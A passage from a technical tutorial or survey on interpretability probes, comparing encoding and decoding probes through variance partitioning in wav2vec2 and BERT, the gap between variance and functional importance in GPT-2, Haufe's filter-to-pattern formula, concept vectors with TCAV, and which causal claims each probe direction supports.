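- Part of speech adds 62 − 60 = 2 points of its own.
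- The remaining 60 + 25 − 62 = 23 points are shared, meaning that either concept could account for them.

The full encoding probe leaves 0.38 of the variance unexplained. Dropping part of speech raises this to 0.40, and dropping word identity raises it to 0.75. A decoding probe might read part of speech from the same activations almost perfectly, even though including it in the encoding probe explains only 2 percentage points more of the variance.

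The shared points exist because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The network may give all nouns something in common, or it may give each word its own vector, and the vectors of nouns happen to be similar. The regression can't distinguish these cases, so the 23 points count toward neither concept's contribution. Two near-duplicate concepts can therefore each have a contribution close to zero even if together they explain most of the activation. To catch this, Shen and colleagues also dropped sets in pairs.

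Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that m sets produce 2^m − 1 parts, so five sets would give 31, and they consider the full split practical only for two or three sets. The "shared" part can also be negative, for example when a unit computes the difference between two strongly correlated quantities. If the quantities have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, each alone explains 10% of the activation and the two together explain 100%, so the shared part is 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 points. The shared part is therefore safer to treat as a correction for overlap than as a portion of the activation.

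Conditional probing makes a similar comparison in the decoding direction, but for one target concept at a time. The encoding probe includes all the listed concepts in a single regression and measures their contributions in the same unit.

### Speakers and speech sounds

In their first experiment, Shen and colleagues compared three versions of wav2vec2, each with 12 layers of 768 units. The base model had learned from audio without labels, a second version had further training to transcribe speech, and they trained the third themselves to identify speakers. In the base model, decoding accuracy varied a great deal from layer to layer. (These figures give every label equal weight, however common it is.)

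| Layer of the base model | Speaker (%) | Phone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| 8 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

At layer 12, decoding was twice as accurate for the speaker as for the phone. But at every layer of this model, dropping the acoustic features from the encoding probe raised unexplained variance more than dropping the speaker labels did. Dropping the phonetic features also had a larger effect than dropping the speaker labels. Most of the variation from frame to frame comes from the changing sound, which a probe that decodes the speaker can ignore.

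Overlap between the sets could hide a larger contribution from the speaker, since a person's voice affects pitch and other acoustic measurements. To check this, Shen and colleagues tried to predict the speaker from the acoustic features and got 6.1% right, compared with about 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker. That is about 15 times the baseline, so there is some overlap, but it seems modest.

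Speaker identity contributed less in the model further trained to transcribe speech than in the base model. In the transcription model's upper layers, phonetic features contributed more and acoustic features less. These changes make sense because the model has to produce the same text whoever is talking.

The effect was much stronger in the model trained to identify speakers. In layers 9 to 12, the full probe explained nearly all of the variance. From about layer 7 onwards, dropping the acoustic or phonetic features made almost no difference, but dropping the speaker labels pushed unexplained variance close to 1. The speaker labels are the same for every frame of a person's speech, so a probe that relies on them predicts nearly the same vector each time. For this to be accurate, the model must produce almost the same activation for a given speaker whatever the sound. The decoding probe could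 still identify phones from the little variation that remained.

This result may not hold for speaker-identification models in general. Shen and colleagues trained the model on the same 100 hours of recordings that supplied the probe's data, so it had learned to distinguish the speakers in that data. A publicly available version of wav2vec2, trained to identify speakers in a different collection, gave results similar to the base model's. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar speakers or differences in the training procedure could explain this.

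### Syntax and vocabulary

In the second experiment, Shen and colleagues tested whether activations contain syntactic information beyond what the words supply, using BERT, the base wav2vec2 and the version that transcribes speech. In all three, dropping either the syntactic or the lexical set raised unexplained variance, so each set explained variance that the other didn't. The lexical set contributed more than the syntactic set in every model, and both contributed more in BERT than in the speech models. Training wav2vec2 to transcribe speech made its activations somewhat harder to predict overall but increased the contributions of both sets.

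This is evidence against the view that syntax is decodable only because it correlates with vocabulary, but the control for vocabulary is imperfect. A fastText vector is a compressed description of a word, and a linear classifier could predict part of speech from it only 63% of the time. A part-of-speech label may therefore help the probe by supplying information about the word that the vector lacks. The syntactic set also includes each word's position in the sentence. BERT adds a position vector to every token at the input, so position would explain some of the variance even if the network encoded no grammar. Shen and colleagues removed the syntactic features all at once, so their result doesn't separate the effect of position from that of the others.

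Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, used a stricter design. They chose 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", with at least ten examples of each use. Knowing the word then doesn't reveal the part of speech, and the overlap largely disappears. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

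M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

Here μ is the overall mean, α is what a word's noun and verb uses have in common, and β is what all the nouns, or all the verbs, have in common. The last term, γ, is the *interaction*, which is specific to one word in one class. Across six language models, the variance of individual tokens divided up as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
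|---|---|
| Word | 19–38% |
| Class (noun or verb) | 1–3% |
| Interaction of word and class | 2–8% |
| Context of the particular sentence | 56–72% |

Part of speech explains very little here, even when word identity can't account for any of the same variation. The interaction between part of speech and word identity is often larger, but the probe used by Shen and colleagues can't represent it because it adds up a fixed effect for each concept. Suppose going from noun to verb moves one unit by 2 for "walk" and by 4 for "play". An additive probe predicts a shift of 3 for both words and counts the difference as unexplained. The researcher could fix this by listing "walk as a verb" as a separate concept, but doing this for every word would add many columns.

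The interaction also carries a lot of information about part of speech. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained probes to tell each word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model from each of their two families, these probes were 90% and 94% accurate, compared with about 50% with shuffled labels. An additive encoding probe can therefore understate how much of the activation depends on part of speech, though the class effect and the interaction together explain at most about a tenth of the variance.

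### What else affects a concept's share

A concept's share depends on which other concepts the researcher lists. If an omitted concept correlates with a listed one, the listed concept's share will include the omitted one's effect. In audiobook recordings, for example, the share for speaker labels would also include the effects of anything constant about a reader's microphone and room. The effects of omitted concepts that correlate with nothing on the list remain in the unexplained variance. He et al. see this as a reason to use encoding models, because the unexplained variance shows how much researchers have yet to explain. It is also easier to interpret in a network than in a brain. Brain recordings are noisy, so neuroscientists have to estimate how much of the variance any model could explain, often by repeating the same stimulus. A network normally produces the same activation for the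 same input, so whatever the probe fails to explain is due to missing concepts, the form of the regression or too little data.

The number of columns in a set also affects how much it contributes. Ivanova and colleagues had warned that richer sets of features fit better, and Shen and colleagues measured the effect by compressing their 100-number word vectors. With 25 numbers, the size of the acoustic set, the lexical contribution to the base wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value, and with 10 it fell to about 29%. Larger sets contribute more because they describe the input in more detail. When Shen and colleagues kept a set's columns but shuffled its rows, so that the values no longer matched the right frames, the results were almost the same as when they removed the set entirely.

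This weakens the finding that vocabulary matters more than syntax, since the lexical vectors are richer than the syntactic labels. The finding about speakers holds up better, because the speaker set has more than 200 columns and still contributed less than the set of 25 acoustic measurements. Shen and colleagues consider it most reliable to compare the same set across models, because the size of the set then stays constant.

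How a researcher represents a concept also affects the encoding probe's score. Replacing the probabilities of all the phones with only the most likely phone lowered the score, because it discarded information about the alternatives.

Ridge regression also applies a single penalty λ to every set, which neuroscientists have identified as a further problem. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that the best penalty depends on a set's size, its internal correlations and how well it predicts, so one value rarely suits all sets. Their remedy, *banded* ridge regression, uses a separate λ for each set and tends to exclude sets that are redundant or don't help. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial for brain-imaging researchers, also recommends it. Shen and colleagues used a single λ. The penalty probably had little influence on their results because they had 230,000 examples and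 only a few hundred columns, but it could matter a lot in a smaller study.

Finally, the share depends on which inputs the researcher samples. For a single yes-or-no concept, it is

share = p(1 − p) ‖mean difference‖² / total variance

where p is the fraction of inputs that have the concept and the mean difference is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. If half the inputs have the concept, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If 1% have it, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so the share is roughly 25 times smaller for the same mean difference and total variance. A rare concept will explain almost nothing in a natural sample of text, however strongly the network responds when it appears. The rest of the variation changes with the sample as well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of a language model's variance lay along a direction that a probe had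 found for distinguishing true from false statements. Across nine tasks, the figure at one layer ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

### Why a share of variance is not evidence of use

Suppose a network reads restaurant reviews to decide whether to recommend the restaurant, and one of its layers has only two units. Unit 1 is +10 for long reviews and −10 for short ones. Unit 2 is +0.1 for positive reviews and −0.1 for negative ones. Long and short reviews are equally common, as are positive and negative ones, so unit 1 has a variance of 100 and unit 2 has a variance of 0.01. Length and sentiment are independent. The final layer recommends the restaurant if unit 2 is above zero and ignores unit 1.

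In an encoding probe, length explains 99.99% of the variance and sentiment explains 0.01%. But changing unit 1 never affects the recommendation, while flipping the sign of unit 2 always reverses it.

The reason is that a unit's effect on the output depends on the weight that the next layer gives it as well as on how much it varies. If the final layer computes a score o = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two uncorrelated units, then

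Var(o) = w₁² Var(x₁) + w₂² Var(x₂)

With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, unit 1 contributes 0 × 100 = 0 to the score's variance and unit 2 contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1. Unit 2 accounts for all the variation in the score, but the encoding probe's shares reflect only the units' variances.

The scale of a unit can even be arbitrary. If we multiply everything that feeds into unit 2 by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weight by 1,000, the network gives the same output for every review, but unit 2 now has a variance of 10,000, and sentiment explains 99% of the total variance instead of 0.01%. Some researchers, including Houghton and colleagues, rescale every unit to a variance of 1 before fitting so that a few very large units don't dominate. In this example, length and sentiment would then explain 50% each, which still doesn't show that the output doesn't depend on length.

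Trained networks can show the same mismatch. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new examples, through separate outputs, so both mattered equally to what it did. The researchers then used regression to predict the activations in the last layer before the output from each fact. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this kind of network, the easy fact explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

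The hard fact could have looked small because the network represented it in pieces that a single yes-or-no label would miss. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the label with a separate column for every combination of the four inputs, which captures any function of them. A large gap remained when the network had learned both facts at once, and it disappeared only when they both used these columns and trained the network on the hard fact first. The share therefore partly reflected the order of learning, which did not affect how the finished network used either fact.

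They also intervened on the activations. For each fact, they took the difference between the regression's predictions with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of that vector. This flipped the network's answer about that fact on every test example, and affected its answer about the other fact only when the change to the activations was extremely large. The hard fact needed a much smaller change. For these two facts, the regression found directions that the network uses, but the share of the activation each fact explained was a misleading measure of its importance.

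In their experiments, concepts with more possible values also tended to explain more variance near the output. Rarer concepts explained less, though some of that follows from the p(1 − p) formula alone. Colour, the easiest property to learn, explained the most variance in some image models, while shape, the hardest, explained the most in others.

Similar evidence comes from a language model that nobody trained for the purpose. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) studied the final layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 768 units per layer. Two directions carry 90% of the variance in that layer. When Quemy removed all the variation along these two directions but kept their average values, the model's predictions on a test passage were no worse. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which together carry 99% of it, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction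 error) from 29 to 269.

Quemy also pushed the activations a fixed distance in different directions and measured the change in output probabilities with KL divergence. The change averaged 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance and 0.56 for random directions. On its own, this comparison is slightly unfair to the high-variance directions, because a push of fixed length is small relative to how much the activations normally vary along them. But removing all the variation along the top two did no harm in the first test, which answers the objection for those two.

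An encoding probe could score very well on this layer by predicting only those two directions, while explaining almost nothing that affects the next word. Its score would also miss any dependence on a unit's average value, because unexplained variance measures only departures from the average. Earlier work had found that a few units in language models have huge, nearly fixed values, and that setting them to zero severely impairs the model. Quemy suspects that the two dominant directions in GPT-2 correspond to such units. Setting a unit to zero removes its average as well as its variation, and the model seems to need the average.

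Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found much the same in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping only eight directions, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, as in the formula for Var(o) above. However, it also reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. If that were so, the high-variance directions would be the important ones. The perplexity results are more convincing than this part of the explanation.

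The mismatch is worse in some models than in others. Quemy found that in the small Pythia-70M model, 309 of the 512 directions are needed to reach 90% of the final layer's variance, and the directions with the most variance are roughly the ones that matter most to the output. In Qwen models, the variance is also spread widely in the final layer, but a single direction accounts for 90% of it in the middle layers. All six models in the study needed between 70% and 90% of their final layer's directions to predict text almost as well as they did with all of them, regardless of where the variance was concentrated. A concept's share of the variance may therefore be a reasonable first guess at its importance in one layer but badly wrong in another layer of the same model.

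## Converting a decoding direction into an encoding direction

A linear decoding probe gives every unit a weight, but a unit with a large weight may not represent the concept at all. Training selects the weights that best predict the concept, and some of them may only cancel out unrelated activity. For linear probes, a short formula converts the weights into the direction an encoding probe would estimate.

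### Why the weights mislead

Haufe and colleagues worked with brain recordings, but their simplest example applies equally well to two units of a network:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the concept and d is an unrelated signal, such as a heartbeat in a brain recording. The unit x₂ has nothing to do with the concept, but x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best linear probe has the weights [1, −1] and the two units look equally important. The nonzero weights imply only that at least one of the units carries the concept.

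Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weight vector a *filter* and contrast it with a *pattern*, which lists how much each unit changes when the concept changes. If s increases by 1, x₁ increases by 1 and x₂ stays the same, so the pattern is [1, 0].

In another of their examples, the unit without the concept gets the larger weight. There are two classes. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages zero in both. Within each class, the units vary with this covariance matrix:

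[[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

The best filter is proportional to [1, 2]. On its own, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.04, which is zero apart from sampling error. The combination x₁ + 2x₂ has a correlation of 0.92. The noise tends to push the two units in opposite directions, so adding 2x₂ reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42 while keeping the gap between the class averages at 3.

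A weight of zero also doesn't show that a unit lacks the concept. If x₁ = s and x₂ is s plus some noise, the best filter is [1, 0], because x₂ adds nothing that x₁ doesn't already provide, but the pattern is [1, 1].

### The formula

Suppose a researcher has linear probes for K concepts on a layer with M units, and has subtracted the average from every unit. The formula uses these quantities:

- W has M rows and K columns, and each column is one probe's filter.
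- ŝ = WᵀX is the list of K probe outputs for an activation X, before any threshold.
- Cov(X) is the M × M covariance matrix of the activations.
- Cov(ŝ) is the K × K covariance matrix of the probe outputs.
- A has M rows and K columns, and each column is one concept's pattern.

The theorem is

A = Cov(X) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

Haufe and colleagues prove that, for any set of filters whose outputs ŝ aren't redundant, exactly one model of the form X = Aŝ + ε has a residual ε that is uncorrelated with ŝ. The conversion gives the A in that model.

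The easiest way to see why is to fit an encoding probe that uses the decoding probes' outputs in place of the labels. Least squares picks the A that minimises the average of ‖X − Aŝ‖², and the standard solution is

A = Cov(X, ŝ) Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

Since ŝ = WᵀX, the covariance between X and ŝ is Cov(X)W, which gives the theorem. The assumption about the residual always holds for a least-squares fit, because if the residual were still correlated with ŝ, a different A would reduce the error. So the assumption holds for any network, and the formula returns a pattern whether the probe is good or bad.

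For the example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, let s and d be independent, with Var(s) = 1 and Var(d) = 4. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4:

Cov(X) W = [[5, 4], [4, 4]] [1, −1]ᵀ = [5 − 4, 4 − 4]ᵀ = [1, 0]ᵀ

The probe's output is s, which has variance 1, so dividing by the variance changes nothing, and the pattern is [1, 0], as it should be. Inverting the filter would have given the wrong pattern. Its pseudoinverse, the usual substitute when a matrix has no inverse, is [0.5, −0.5], which still includes x₂ because the calculation doesn't account for how the units vary together.

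For a single concept, the formula reduces to the covariance of each unit with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. So the researcher doesn't need to compute the layer's full covariance matrix, which has 16 million entries for a layer with 4,000 units.

The formula simplifies further for a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, where the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each unit with the label. For a yes-or-no concept, this makes the pattern proportional to the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, a common classifier. In both cases, a researcher who has the labels can skip the probe and subtract the two means. The formula is more useful for probes fitted in other ways and for methods that find directions without labels.

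For a single concept, the filter and its pattern point in the same direction exactly when multiplying the filter by Cov(X) only rescales it. This always happens if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If the units are uncorrelated but have unequal variances, the filter and the pattern still show the same units carrying the concept, with the same signs, but with different relative weights. Neighbouring units in a trained network are rarely uncorrelated, so one can't rely on either kind of agreement.

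### How large the difference is

Haufe and colleagues measured the gap between decoding weights and the encoding pattern in a simulation where they knew the true pattern. They arranged 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid and generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. The concept appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger, unrelated signal appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. They fitted three kinds of logistic regression to predict the concept and correlated the resulting weights with the true pattern.

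| Logistic regression | Correlation of filter with true pattern |
|---|---|
| No penalty on the weights | 0.44 |
| Penalty that favours zero weights | 0.65 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.76 |

After conversion, all the patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The filters also put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained no trace of the concept. These weights were consistent enough across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The penalties helped somewhat, but a filter can have few nonzero weights even when the concept is spread across many channels.

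The gap can be even larger in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated filters, patterns and mean differences for 150 of their probes, which predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning will let the model answer correctly at once. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between filter and pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of roughly 73 and 77 degrees. The pattern and the mean difference had almost the same direction, with a median similarity of 0.99. The theory guarantees this only for least-squares probes, but it also held for these probes, which were penalised logistic regressions.

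The filters also depended more than the patterns on the choice of training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median similarity was 0.82 for Llama's filters and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for the patterns in both models. This difference would be expected if part of the filter cancels noise, since the noise differs somewhat from sample to sample.

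### Concept vectors in image networks

Researchers who study image networks often represent a concept by a *concept activation vector*, a direction meant to point from activations without the concept to activations with it. Most train a linear classifier and use its weights, which form a filter. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed using the pattern instead. They regress the activations on the concept label, which for a yes-or-no label gives the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

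To test which vector is more accurate, they needed to know the true direction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated pictures of cartoon birds in which a single part, such as the beak or wings, determined the species. They could then compare a network's activations for the same picture with and without the concept, and take the change as the true direction for that picture.

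In VGG16, a standard image network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The filter was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Rescaling the units before training brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer. The pattern has an advantage in this comparison because a mean difference estimates the average of the changes that define the true direction. Still, the true direction is the right standard for anyone who wants to know how activations move when the concept changes.

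One such use is a concept sensitivity test called TCAV. For each picture that contains the concept, the researcher multiplies the concept vector v by the gradient g, which lists how much the network's output changes with each unit:

sensitivity = g · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with a positive sensitivity. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent influence.

The choice of vector can reverse the result. Take the two units x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d again, and two possible outputs:

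| Output | Gradient | Does it depend on s? | Sensitivity with filter [1, −1] | Sensitivity with pattern [1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = d | [0, 1] | No | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ = s + 2d | [1, 1] | Yes | 0 | 1 |

With the filter, a researcher would conclude that the concept suppresses an output it can't affect, and would miss the concept's effect on an output that does depend on it. Pahde and colleagues ran a similar test on a two-unit model whose output didn't depend on the concept. As they rotated the unrelated signal, the sensitivity measured with the filter changed, while that measured with the pattern stayed at zero.

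They then tried the cartoon birds, where only one part distinguishes each species. A network that classifies the birds well has to rely on that part, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible with patterns but closer to 0.5 with filters. For wings in VGG16, noise in the filter made the overall sensitivity negative, which would mean that having the right wings counted against the species. In a third network, ResNet18, filters and patterns both got perfect scores.

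Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to make networks rely less on the timestamp, by training them further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity. In VGG16, they estimated that the timestamp initially accounted for 62% of the evidence behind the network's predictions. Using the pattern reduced this to 26%, while four kinds of filter reduced it only to between 54% and 60%. This advantage was much smaller in the other networks. In ResNet18, using the pattern raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best filter, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%.

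Pahde and colleagues still recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present, which is what filters are optimised for.

### Learning both directions together

All of these methods start from a labelled concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for concepts without labels and learn a filter and a pattern for each one. They work with patches of an image and assume that the activation for a patch is a sum:

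X = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + distractors + constant

Each sᵢ is the pattern of one concept, and αᵢ is how strongly that concept is present in the patch. The filter wᵢ has to recover αᵢ from X, and the pattern then follows from the single-concept formula:

sᵢ = Cov(X, wᵢᵀX) / Var(wᵢᵀX)

This estimate is distorted when concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the strengths of the two concepts are negatively correlated across patches, and the car's estimated pattern points partly away from the tree's. Doumanoglou and colleagues solve this by computing the covariance and variance only over patches where the filter detects the concept. They assume that within those patches, the strengths of the other concepts don't depend on how strongly that concept is present.

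Their synthetic test shows how much this matters. It has three equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, eight units and two distractors. A concept's strength is uniformly distributed between 2.75 and 5 when the concept is present and between 0 and 2.25 when it is absent. Even with perfect knowledge of the strengths, the ordinary formula gives

s₁ − 0.4s₂ − 0.4s₃

for the first concept, since the covariance between two strengths is −0.84 and the variance of each is 2.10. Using only patches with the concept, Doumanoglou and colleagues recovered all three patterns essentially perfectly.

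They then ran the complete method without access to the strengths or labels. Each filter detected exactly one true concept without error, and the patterns again matched the true directions. The filters' estimates of the strengths had a typical error of 0.06, after adjusting for the average.

One important training term made each filter perpendicular to the other concepts' patterns, to keep those concepts from affecting its output. Without this term, the filters still detected the concepts, but the typical error in the strengths rose to 0.31 and the patterns were less accurate. A probe can therefore classify perfectly and still give a poor pattern, because classification only requires its output to be on the correct side of a threshold.

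The synthetic data follow the assumed sum exactly, which real activations may not. Nobody knows the true patterns in real networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked the computed patterns indirectly. They repeatedly adjusted the pixels of an image containing a concept to increase the filter's output, and recorded how the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction of movement. The agreement was clearly worse when they computed the patterns from all patches instead of only those with the concept. Images optimised this way look unnatural, so the check doesn't establish that activations move in the same direction across ordinary photographs.

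### What a pattern depends on

A pattern describes how activations vary with whatever the probe extracts, which may not be the concept. Ridge regression shows how this can go wrong. As the penalty on large weights grows, the filter for x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d turns from [1, −1] towards [1, 0]. The probe's output is then close to x₁, which still contains d. Applying the formula to [1, 0] gives

[5, 4] / 5 = [1, 0.8]

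so x₂ now appears to carry the concept almost as strongly as x₁ does. Haufe and colleagues advise checking the probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. That would help here, because x₁ has a correlation of only 0.45 with s, but the perfect classifiers in the synthetic test show that good accuracy isn't always enough.

Using the labels directly avoids this problem but leaves another. If positive restaurant reviews tend to be longer than negative ones, the mean difference for sentiment will include some of the direction for length. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend the mean difference only when other factors are controlled. When they trained image classifiers not to rely on the background behind a bird, the mean difference gave better results than the probes they tried. A researcher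 who can't balance the data can instead use an encoding probe that includes length as well as sentiment.

Units with very large variance can also distort a pattern, because a pattern is based on covariance, which grows with a unit's scale. A unit with a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.02 with a concept gets a larger entry than a unit with a standard deviation of 1 that tracks the concept perfectly. Some language models have a few of these high-variance units, and a chance correlation in one of them could dominate the pattern. Haufe and colleagues suggest looking at correlations alongside covariances in such cases. But correlations can understate a concept in high-variance units, as happened in their 64-channel simulation in the corner the concept shared with the stronger signal.

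Even an accurate pattern only describes how the layer expresses the concept. Like the probes, the formula uses nothing from later layers, which may read the concept through a different filter. To try to include this information, Doumanoglou and colleagues added a training term that moves each activation to a point on every filter's decision boundary and rewards directions for which the network's prediction is then uncertain too. They then shifted activations along each pattern and counted the patterns that affected at least one class significantly more than random directions did. In EfficientNet, the count rose from 93 of 1,120 patterns to 673, although some of the increase may come from the perpendicularity term, which they added at the same time. In ResNet18, the count barely changed, from 291 to 304 of 448.

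## Which causal conclusions each direction allows

Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal claims a probe of brain activity can support. This depends on the probe's direction and on whether the labels describe something that came before or after the activity. The part of their analysis that also applies to artificial networks shows why neither kind of probe tests whether a network uses a concept.

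### Causes and conditional independence

In their framework, A causes B if setting A from outside changes the distribution of B. A causal graph has an arrow A → B if the effect is direct, meaning that it doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph. Three small graphs are enough for what follows:

- **Chain, A → B → C.** A and C are dependent, but once we know B, A tells us nothing more about C. They are *conditionally independent* given B.
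- **Fork, A ← B → C.** Again, A and C are dependent but become independent given B.
- **Collider, A → B ← C.** A and C are independent but become dependent given B. If A and C are two dice and B is their total, neither die tells us anything about the other until we know the total.

Inferring a causal graph from data requires two assumptions. The causal Markov condition implies that two variables can be dependent only if one causes the other or they share a cause, which is known as Reichenbach's principle. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly.

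### Stimuli and responses

In a stimulus experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity, as when a researcher plays a sound and records the brain. The experimenter can randomise this condition. In a response experiment, the condition is something the person does after the activity, so the experimenter cannot randomise it. An example is using brain activity to predict which hand a person is about to move.

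Weichwald and colleagues call a measured variable Xᵢ relevant for encoding if it depends on the condition at all. It is relevant for decoding if it still depends on the condition given all the other measurements, so that leaving it out would make the best possible decoder worse. With S for a stimulus and R for a response, there are four cases:

| Probe | If Xᵢ is relevant | If Xᵢ is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
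| Encoding, X from S | S affects Xᵢ | S does not affect Xᵢ |
| Decoding, S from X | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Encoding, X from R | Xᵢ causes R, or they share a cause | Xᵢ does not cause R |
| Decoding, R from X | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

When probes are considered individually, only an encoding probe with a randomised stimulus supports an unambiguous causal conclusion. Suppose Xᵢ depends statistically on the stimulus S. By Reichenbach's principle, either S causes Xᵢ, Xᵢ causes S, or a hidden variable H causes both. If the experimenter chose S by tossing a coin, neither the brain nor a hidden variable influenced it, so S causes Xᵢ.

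That argument fails for responses. R comes after Xᵢ, so it cannot cause Xᵢ, but experimenters cannot randomize R, so a hidden common cause remains possible. For example, in the graph X₂ ← X₁ → R, X₂ varies with the response because X₁ causes both, and changing X₂ would not affect the response.

Decoding probes fail in both settings. Two graphs show why for stimuli:

- **S → X₁ ← X₂.** The stimulus has no effect on X₂. But X₂ explains some of the variation in X₁ that S didn't cause, so a decoder does better with it. Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example has this form.
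- **S → X₁ → X₂.** The stimulus does affect X₂, but only through X₁, so X₂ adds nothing for a decoder that already has X₁.

Brain activity can be relevant for decoding a response without causing it, even though the decoder runs in the same direction as the brain, from activity to behaviour. For example, in the causal graph X₂ → X₁ ← H → R, where H is unmeasured and R is the response, X₁ and X₂ are both relevant for decoding R, but neither causes it.

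In *The right tool for the right question*, Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017) illustrate this with two linear systems, each with four brain variables. They calculated the weights that each kind of model would have with unlimited data.

| Setting | Quantity | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | True effect of the stimulus | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stimulus | Encoding weight | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
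| Stimulus | Decoding weight | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulus | Decoding weight, 1st variable left out | – | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Response | True effect on the response | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Response | Encoding weight | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Response | Decoding weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Response | Decoding weight, 3rd variable left out | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | −0.4 |

Only encoding with a stimulus leads to the correct causal conclusion. In the response system, the variable with no effect has the largest encoding weight. In the stimulus system, the third variable has a positive effect, but leaving out one variable is enough to make its decoding weight negative. Variables are always left out in practice because nobody records the whole brain.

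### Comparing the two directions on the same data

A decoding model is more informative when compared with an encoding model fitted to the same data. If Xᵢ is relevant for encoding but not for decoding, the stimulus affects Xᵢ only through other measured variables, because a direct effect would remain after conditioning on those variables. If Xᵢ is relevant only for decoding, it isn't an effect of the stimulus, but it helps to interpret the variables that the stimulus does affect. In response experiments, a variable relevant only for encoding can't be a direct cause of the response.

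Weichwald and colleagues tried this on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Eighteen men rested while a screen was blank, then planned a reach when it showed two balls, one marking the position of their arm and the other a target. The researchers separated the recordings into six sources and measured the strength of each source's 8–14 Hz rhythm during rest and planning. They dropped one participant because of muscle activity in the recordings.

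All six sources varied with the instruction. To test decoding, the researchers trained a classifier on all six, scrambled one source at a time and checked whether accuracy fell. It fell reliably for only two sources, one in sensorimotor cortex and one in visual cortex. The researchers concluded that the instruction directly affected at least one of these two and affected the other four only indirectly.

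The conclusion about the other four sources is weaker because it relies on a failure to detect a contribution as evidence that there was none. For some participants, the classifier was barely better than chance (accuracy ranged from 53% to 84%), and one of the four sources had a p-value of 0.126, just above the 0.10 the researchers required to call it irrelevant. The planning screen also always came after the rest screen and showed two balls, so the effect attributed to the instruction includes the effect of seeing the balls.

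### The link from activation to output

In an artificial network, the input concept comes first, then the activation, then the output (O):

Y → X → O

When labels describe the input, the researcher is in the stimulus setting. If the researcher controls the inputs so that only the concept varies, an encoding probe can show that the concept affects the activation. Neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X) includes the output, so neither encoding nor decoding results are evidence about whether the model uses that activation to produce its output.

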